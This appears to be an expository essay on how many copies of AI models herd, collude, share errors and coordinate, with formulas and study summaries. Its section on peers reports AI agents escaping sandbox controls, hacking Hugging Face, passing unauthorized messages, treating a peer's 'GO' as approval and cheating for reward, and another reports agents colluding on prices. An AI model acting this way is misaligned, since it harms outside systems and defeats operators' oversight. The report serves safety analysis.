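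In a second test, by contrast, a copy did worse if it trusted every source. The copy had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted the other scouts' reports. Nobody warned the copy that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% for Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

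A general instruction to be more trusting or more suspicious can't solve both problems. In both tests, a copy may hear one peer say something that three others don't, so it can't tell the two cases apart just by counting the peers on each side. If it tends to believe a lone peer, it will accept both the decisive fact in the first test and the lie in the second, and if it tends to dismiss a lone peer, it will reject both.

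The content of the messages can distinguish the hidden profile from the scout test. In the hidden profile, the lone fact is new to the other copies but doesn't contradict anything they know, while in the scout test, the false report conflicts with other reports about the same thing. An operator can therefore have copies pass on facts with their sources, keep a record of which sources others have contradicted, and collect each copy's private facts before any copy states a preference. Anthropic makes a similar point about human institutions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

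Better reasoning may also help, since Mythos 5 did well on both tests. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo, in which methods that made models more resistant to wrong peers generally made them less open to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and openness when a model could work out the answer for itself, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions, one of them about short facts.

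### Matching prices without a private channel

Copies can also follow one another because it is profitable. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each was told to maximize its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

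A public price board can be enough to keep copies from undercutting one another. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for an item and charge 15, and 100 buyers split evenly among them. Each seller earns 25 × 5 = 125 a round. A seller who drops to 14.99 wins all the buyers and earns 499, a gain of 374. But if the others see the cut and lower their prices to cost, the first seller loses the 125 a round it used to earn, which cancels the gain after three rounds. Copies that expect this response have no reason to cut their prices, and they can work this out without exchanging messages.

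Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price, but one close to cost. Anthropic's account reports that the prices matched but not how far above cost they were. An operator who runs agents for competing sellers should therefore compare prices with costs as well as with one another. The operator also shouldn't assume that blocking messages keeps the agents independent.

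### Why studies of markets disagree

Markets combine both problems, because a price reflects what other traders have done and may also reflect what they know. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than people. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with copies of one of four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and saw all earlier trades.

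The models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on how the market set its price, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They traded the same way whatever their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they did so, they went against the earlier trades.

This isn't always good judgment. In one version the price never changed, which makes the game almost the same as the bug hunt above. Following the others would have been the better choice in about a third of decisions, yet the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often calculated the asset's value from the private signal alone. Traders who ignore one another this way are each wrong 30% of the time, while a long line of perfectly rational imitators would settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. But the independent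 traders' choices still reflect their private signals, so an outsider who counted a hundred of those choices could almost always tell what the asset was worth.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when following others was optimal. In a version where it was optimal in 82% of decisions, the models followed others in 47%, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Real operators rarely know when copying is optimal, so this instruction is hard to give in practice. Still, the result shows that the models' reluctance to herd depends on the prompt.

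In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that simply corrected a gap between price and value. The remainder was more strongly correlated between pairs of capable models than between pairs of weaker ones. They estimate that, because of this correlation, averaging over even an unlimited number of such traders would cut the variance of the remainder only by about half, from 0.021 for a single model to 0.010.

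The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than it appears from the statistics, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. The test also compared different models rather than copies of one model.

The researchers then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the value. This changed when every trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to use a lower figure. In markets with only language model traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three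 models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The two studies test different things, and the song experiment tests a third.

| Setting | What each copy had of its own | What it saw of the others | What could make copies act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee's market | A private signal with a stated accuracy | Every earlier trade, and the price | Giving up the signal to follow earlier trades |
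| Ross and colleagues' market | Its cash and holdings | Only the price | The same reading of the same news |
| Song recommendations | A persona with favorite genres | A running count of recommendations | Popularity affecting which songs they read and recommended |

Traders who ignore one another can still all sell on the same morning if they read the same false report. Hansen and Lee explicitly exclude that risk from their study, so their results don't contradict those of Ross and colleagues. Their design also made independent judgment easier, because a trader told that its signal is right 70% of the time can calculate a value. A song has no such number, which may be why the count had more influence there. The models in the Federal Reserve study were also older. The misleading comments in the other study included an instruction to act on them, so that result partly measures obedience.

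The results of other market experiments depend just as much on design. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models traded in a type of market where people usually create bubbles, but prices mostly stayed near the asset's underlying value. In *Ex Machina* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had models decide whether to withdraw money from a fund, where the best choice depends partly on what others do. The models' beliefs differed enough to weaken coordination. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes another experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their context, and notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

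### Peers as a reason to continue

The most serious known case of agents citing their peers comes from OpenAI. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from copies of one unreleased research model, which were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages.

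OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' messages to one another began to influence their reasoning. One agent recognized that its task didn't permit harm to real outside systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although its peer had no authority to approve anything. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites an OpenAI presentation in which another agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to carry on.

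Not every agent followed the group. Some read the messages and left, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Others objected to particular tactics, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model can therefore respond differently to the same group, probably because their contexts differ.

OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident: adopting one another's goals, cheating to earn reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, and communicating without authorization. The company believes the communication grew out of training in which agents are meant to work together, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

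It is still unclear how much the peers' example mattered. Many agents already had the same motive, because 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Its peers may therefore have given it a justification for something it was inclined to do anyway. The agents also shared useful discoveries, so some may have joined because the messages made the attack possible, not because others were taking part.

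*The Hugging Face Cascade*, an exploratory essay that draws on an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, interprets the attack as a cascade in which each agent joins once enough others have joined to meet its threshold. Among 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% in ten hours. In the essay's model, the same rise would have taken about 20 minutes if all agents had identical thresholds, so the essay concludes that their thresholds varied. But only two points on the real curve have been published, the conversion from rounds in the model to minutes is rough, and there is no evidence that the agents could see how many others had joined. Information spreading slowly among the agents could produce a similar curve without any thresholds.

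The outside investigation also covered only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whereas OpenAI traces the first message between agents to May. A more direct test would restart copies from the same saved contexts in a sealed environment, with and without their peers' messages, and compare how many continue. Until such results exist, operators can at least prevent copies from approving one another's restricted actions. Copies may still use facts that their peers send, but the scaffolding should accept approval only from the operator or a program the operator has authorized.

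## Estimating how often the copies are wrong together

Copies can make the same mistake even if they never see one another's work. Keeping their answers private prevents a cascade, but it doesn't make them independent. An operator who has copies vote or check one another needs to estimate how many independent opinions the copies provide.

### The effective number of copies

Suppose N copies answer the same questions, and each is wrong on a share w of them. Record every answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that one copy's record has variance w(1 − w). Let r be the average correlation between the records of two copies. The variance of the fraction of copies that are wrong is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N². This comes to

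w(1 − w) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

For M independent copies, the variance would be w(1 − w)/M. The effective number of copies is the M that makes the two equal:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of copies is N when the correlation r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r as the fleet grows. A fleet of any size is therefore equivalent to at most ten independent copies if the correlation is 0.1, and at most two if it is 0.5.

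To estimate r, an operator can run several copies on questions with known answers and count how often two copies are both wrong. If the share of such cases is b, then

r = (b − w²) / (w(1 − w))

In the earlier example of a model that errs on 9% of inputs, two copies were both wrong on 8.1%. This gives r = 0.89, so forty such copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

### Why more votes stop helping

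Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and only 20% of the time on the other 30. It scores 69% overall. Two copies are both wrong on 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 19.9% of questions, about twice the 9.6% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation r between their errors is therefore about 0.48, and 101 copies are worth about two independent ones. The table shows how majority votes among different numbers of copies score.

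| Copies voting | Right on the 70 easier questions | Right on the 30 harder ones | Right overall | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 10% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 1% | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70.0% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. It removes occasional mistakes on easier questions, but also occasional right answers on harder ones. Three copies do slightly better here than 101.

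Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove that as the number of copies grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of copies give the right answer, it wins when the other votes are scattered over many wrong answers, but loses when 45% of copies give the same wrong answer.

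They also prove that on yes-or-no questions, voting among any number of copies can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), where p is a single copy's accuracy. If p is 69% and r is 0.9, the limit is about four percentage points.

The effective number alone doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be. Suppose a copy is always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Then r is 0.25 and the effective number for 101 copies is less than four, yet their majority vote is right about 99% of the time, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. An operator should therefore measure both r and the share of test questions on which most copies are wrong.

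### What copies of one model are worth

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small models with downloadable weights, running up to 30 copies of each on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation between the copies' errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 depending on the model, so 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Going from two voters to 30 raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. The theory predicted voting accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

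Eleven of the models had to answer before giving any reasons, unlike most agents. The two that reasoned first had a lower average correlation, 0.66 compared with 0.81, and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes. These two are the better guide to a working fleet, but even at a correlation of 0.66, a fleet of any size is worth at most about 1.5 independent copies.

Raising the temperature lowers the correlation between the copies' errors but doesn't necessarily make the majority vote more accurate. In one experiment, raising one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the copies disagree more, and it became more common for at least one of them to be right. The majority's accuracy stayed the same because the added variety was mostly different wrong answers.

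Averaging numerical estimates from many copies doesn't remove the errors they share. On questions such as how many piano tuners work in a city, copies of a model tended to be wrong in the same direction and by a similar factor. This shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even an unlimited number of copies could have removed only the other 13%.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a larger test, in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. Li and Hai assumed that each vote depends on whether a hidden score passes a threshold, and estimated the correlation between these scores. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority vote of three copies barely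 reduced the losses from wrong decisions.

Correlations between hidden scores are not on the same scale as r, so they don't belong in the formula for the effective number. Li and Hai use another formula for the error rate that remains when an unlimited number of equally accurate reviewers vote:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is one reviewer's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.84 leaves an error rate of about 18%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer.

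### Whether different models make different mistakes

Li and Hai found a correlation of about 0.6 between hidden scores of models from different families. By their formula, using different models lowers the remaining error from 18% to about 14%, a much smaller reduction than independent models would give.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured how often models that judge text are wrong together. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones, and the first five provided almost all of that.

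The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the right answers.

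Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a minority reading. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when models chose the better of two responses. Most of the judges, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, are now old.

A vote among several possible answers also depends on whether the models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a harder set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

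Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones therefore leaves fewer errors, but a larger share of them coincide.

The highest correlation between different models comes from a study of daily stock recommendations. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, the calls were unanimously Buy about 96–97% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

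This figure probably overstates how alike the models were, because it covers only cases in which all three issued a Buy or Sell. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells, most of which must have come when another model issued neither. The study also covers only one market, which mostly rose. Models that always issue a Buy will be right and wrong together, however they reach that answer.

The table separates results for copies from results for different models. It leaves out Li and Hai's correlations because they use another scale.

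| Study | Voters | Correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one model | 0.64–0.93 | 1.07–1.53 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 different models of similar size | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 different models, chosen for the best joint result | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Zhang | 3 different models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

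For copies, the only figures that can go into the formula come from small models answering exam questions. An operator can use them as a warning but has to measure r on the fleet's own work.

### Programs written separately, and copies that review code

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the programs' majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each program on a million random inputs.

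The programmers worked separately and each program was very reliable, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes it to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common designs and overlapping habits of thought, all of which copies of one model have in common.

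In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used 23 models, five kinds of scaffolding and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the original study's screening of 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

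Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a majority of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, and the others failed on about 416 inputs on average, slightly more than a single program. If all 48 programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on fewer than one input. These results are for different models and languages, so groups of copies would probably gain less from voting.

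Reviewing a program differs from writing one, so a copy might notice a mistake that it would also have made. In October 2026, Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewers were three models from other companies and fresh copies of Opus 4.6 that had not seen the writing session.

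A second review by a fresh copy finds some errors that the first missed, but a review by a different model finds more. Two reviews by fresh copies together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Of the errors that at least one of two fresh copies found, both found 52%, compared with 37–46% for pairs of different models.

The benefit may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model did no better than a fresh copy. On the code alone, fresh copies scored higher than the outside models. Having the copy review its work in a fresh context barely helped compared with the original session. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because their origin was uncertain, and could not verify the rest.

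Finding planted errors is also only part of a reviewer's job, because a bad suggestion can break working code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a stricter measure, whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts repairs and new errors separately.

### How question difficulty affects the measurement

Models agree in some cases simply because hard questions are hard for all of them. Researchers disagree about whether to count this as correlation. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data that Kim and colleagues had used. When they let difficulty vary by question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

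*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found the same pattern on 27,842 questions. A measure of agreement that adjusts only for accuracy had a median of 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Ten newer models, all answering the same 1,500 fresh questions, still had a small positive correlation.

Kohli, by contrast, attributes only 7% of the panel's lost accuracy to difficulty. This is probably because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, whereas Jo and colleagues and Zinner inferred it from the models' errors. If a question is easy for people but misleads every model, Kohli treats it as a shared error, while the other two papers treat it as a hard question.

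The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated, because every question they all missed looked hard. When the researchers added models from other companies, they found that some of those questions were hard only for OpenAI's, and the measured correlation rose. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

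For copies of one model, adjusting for question difficulty removes all the correlation, because the copies err independently once the question is fixed. In the 100-question example, the adjusted correlation is zero, yet 101 copies still score 70%. An operator deciding how much to trust a vote should therefore use the unadjusted r.

The adjusted figure instead indicates whether adding another model would help. Suppose three models are each likely to get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If these are the same 30 questions, a vote among the three models will still be right only about 70% of the time. If the sets don't overlap, at most one model is likely to be wrong on any question, so taking the majority answer from many copies of each model and then voting among those three answers would give the right answer almost every time.

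### The dispute over monoculture

A 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan strongly influenced the broader debate over monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains and reassesses it. In the model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own. This is because two separate rankings together contain more information than the shared one, even though each is less accurate.

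Critics of monoculture also worry that one algorithm could exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés, assuming that each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%.

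Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared ranking changes who is left without a job but not how many people are, because the number of jobs stays the same and a firm whose first choice has been hired elsewhere moves on to its next choice. They also argue that the case for using many algorithms assumes independent errors, and that neither people nor algorithms make errors independently.

Hedden and Raghavan's main defense of a shared system is that it can combine all the information in separate algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates hired the best people. Separate estimates did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such a combined system may be impractical.

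This defense doesn't apply to an ordinary fleet. Their combined system works because each estimate adds new information, whereas a hundred copies with the same inputs mostly repeat one estimate. The argument about jobs doesn't apply either, because a good candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, but no other copy makes up for a wrong date in forty migrated services.

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that decision-makers who share all their information may stop exploring too early. If the better of two options does badly in its first few trials, everyone abandons it. In their simulations, groups that each learned only from their own results identified the better option more often. An operator whose copies share a record of failed methods faces the same risk, and could let some copies work without the record.

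### Events that make every copy fail at once

A value of r measured in ordinary tests doesn't cover events that change the behavior of all copies at once, such as a model update, an error in a shared document or a new line in the standing instructions. If each of 1,000 copies fails independently on 0.1% of days, about one copy fails each day. If the copies instead fail only when a bad document makes them all fail, on one day in a thousand, each copy has the same average failure rate. But a 30-day test would miss the problem 97% of the time, and the fleet would appear never to fail.

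The operator therefore has to introduce such triggers deliberately, for example by putting a wrong figure in a shared document and counting how many copies repeat it. In a comparison run, each copy gets a different document with its own error. Each copy faces one error in both runs, so any increase in joint failures comes from sharing the document. The same test works for a new instruction or model version, with the old one as the comparison. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage if the test misses a trigger.

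Zinner made such comparisons with fleets of different models. Shared wrong evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one, though the test of the newer group had only 100 questions. In a separate stress test, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common, but Zinner doesn't claim that such conflicts occur often in practice. Copies of one model would probably react to shared evidence more uniformly than these mixed fleets did, but the study didn't test that.

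The same mechanism could produce misbehavior as well as mistakes. Agents can spread bad behavior through messages, but Anderson points out that they don't need to communicate. Many copies may read the same code repository or website, and if text there leads one copy to misbehave, it is likely to have the same effect on the others that read it. Evidence that a model has no hidden goal it pursues everywhere would not rule this out, because the misbehavior would arise only when copies read that text.

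Anderson's argument is plausible but untested at scale. The OpenAI incident doesn't show what a shared environment can do by itself, because the agents were exchanging messages. Copies with different histories may also react differently to the same text. Still, the argument gives operators a reason to follow Anderson's advice and use a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family, because a monitor with the same weights may react to the text as the copies do.

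### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on why most copies are wrong. An operator can collect the test questions that most copies get wrong and find out what would have produced the right answer.

Adding a different model helps if it correctly answers the questions the copies get wrong together. Adding models without checking this can lower accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixed team of five scored 83.2%, below the 86.8% its strongest member scored alone, because weaker models outvoted that member. Mixing worked better for numerical estimates, where the combined estimate of five similar models was more accurate than that of the best one alone because their biases partly canceled out. Running different models also costs more, because the operator has to test and maintain each one.

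If the copies lack a fact, a different model will lack it too, so the copies need different evidence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a related problem in training. It distinguishes errors that come from an algorithm's own random choices from errors that come from an unrepresentative sample. Running the algorithm again on the same data can correct the first kind, but in general only more data can correct the second.

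Suppose 1% of good loan applicants belong to an unusual group. A random sample of 100 good applicants includes nobody from that group 37% of the time, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group. With 500 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Copies that read the date 03/04/2026 in a specification may similarly lack the information to tell whether it means March 4 or April 3. Asking more copies doesn't help, but checking the customer's earlier invoices or asking the customer could settle which date the author meant.

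Tools and tests are the strongest remedy where a right answer is easier to recognize than to produce. A vote throws away right answers that only a few copies find, but a test can pick them out. In the 100-question example, at least one of ten copies gets a given hard question right 89% of the time. With a perfect test, ten copies would score about 97%, compared with 70% for 101 copies that vote. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments with school mathematics, a single copy was right 34% of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time.

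Tests written by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which test suites written by language models repeated the errors of the model that wrote the code, and argues for checking against a specification that doesn't come from the model. In the date example, a copy that reads the date as 4 March will also write a test with 4 March as the expected result, so a person or an existing system has to provide that result instead.

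Passing a few hundred random tests is also weak evidence that a program is reliable. All the programs in the study by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 random tests, but they failed on an average of 387 inputs per million. At that rate, 200 tests have only a 7% chance of exposing a failure. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, so an operator can find more of them by writing tests for those passages than by running more random tests.

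## Dividing one project among many copies

Copies that vote or review one another all work on the same question. To finish a large project sooner, an operator can instead give each copy a different part. The copies then don't have to agree, but two may do the same part, their changes may conflict, or one may have to wait for another. Which of these problems occur depends largely on how the work is organized.

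In a flat group, all copies have the same role, and each chooses its own next task. In a planner-worker design, some copies write tasks and others carry them out. When the tasks are fully separate, the operator fixes each copy's share in advance, and the copies don't interact until someone combines their results.

| Organization | Duplicate work | Conflicts | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat group | High, unless copies claim tasks in a shared record | High where copies edit the same files | Low, unless claims or merges form a queue |
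| Planner and workers | Low if planners know the current state | Depends on how well planners separate the tasks | Workers wait when planners fall behind |
| Fully separate tasks | Low, though copies may each write the same helper code | None until someone combines the results | Everyone waits for the slowest share |

Copies that choose their own tasks can duplicate more work than one might expect. If 100 copies each pick one of 100 open tasks at the same moment, uniformly at random, each task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being picked by no one. On average, the copies start about 63 different tasks, and about 37 copies duplicate someone else's work. Copies that prefer the same tasks duplicate even more. A database that lets only one copy claim each task prevents this duplication.

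Planners avoid duplicates too, but they can become a bottleneck. If a planner needs 2 minutes to write a task that takes a worker 30 minutes, it can keep 15 workers busy. Three hundred workers need 20 planners, which then have to coordinate with one another.

Fixed shares are a problem because nobody knows exactly how long each will take. If nine copies finish in one hour and the tenth needs three, the project takes three hours and the other nine copies are idle for two of them.

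The order of the tasks sets a limit that no organization can beat. Let W be the total hours of work, and L the length in hours of the longest chain of tasks in which each needs the result of the one before. N copies then need at least W/N hours and at least L hours. If no copy is ever idle while a task is ready, they need at most

W/N + L

hours. With W = 400 and L = 20, 40 copies take between 20 and 30 hours, and 400 copies take between 20 and 21. Ten times as many copies save a third of the time at most. An operator at that point gains more from breaking up the longest chain than from adding copies.

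### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and organization. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had only part of that budget.

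The effect of using a team depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent, a relative change that would raise a success rate of 30% to about 54%. On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages as peers scored 9.2% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent.

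Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used tokens. Teams struggled with tasks that required many tools, since each member had too little budget to use them properly. Having a central coordinator check the work helped contain mistakes. By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator and 17.2 times in teams whose members worked in isolation.

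The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best organization for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back. The comparison also holds budgets equal, which is a stricter condition than most operators face. An operator who adds copies usually adds budget too, and may be willing to pay more to finish sooner.

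### Swarms that built a game

As a flat group grows, it may combine a smaller share of its work. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 copies to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each copy had its own machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The copies proposed changes as pull requests, which add nothing to the game until an agent merges them.

The share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6's copies opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6's opened 980, but they closed few. The requests often conflicted, and the copies then abandoned them. The three newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, merged most of the requests they opened.

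Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview achieved high merge rates with agents that hardly worked together. Anthropic scored how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, weighting each file by the share the agent wrote itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The median copy of each model was the only one to work on nearly all of its files. Sonnet 5 was the exception, with a high merge rate and a fairly high level of code sharing.

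If each copy changes only its own files, no two copies' changes overlap, however many copies are running. Without that division, overlaps soon become common. Suppose a repository has 200 files, and each copy's current change touches three of them at random. With 10 copies, a change has about a 66% chance of touching no file that another copy is changing. With 80 copies, the chance is under 3%. Two changes to the same file don't always conflict, but someone has to check each overlap, and the number of overlaps grows quickly as copies are added.

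A high merge rate doesn't mean that the parts fit together or that the product is good. All the swarms produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human could play at. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so the bad games are weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated.

Agents lose less by working separately when the parts of a project don't depend on one another, as in a search for security flaws. Anthropic compared two ways of running such a search with Mythos Preview. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. A swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. But the separate agents had been told to concentrate on the core directories, and about half of the swarm's finds lay outside them. Within those directories,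 the swarm found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the benefit is one-sided, because the separate agents found 21 flaws and so would have added only nine to the swarm's total.

### Sixteen copies and one bug

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a flat group, with no planner, that got stuck in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 were writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two copies claimed the same task,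 Git forced the second to pick another.

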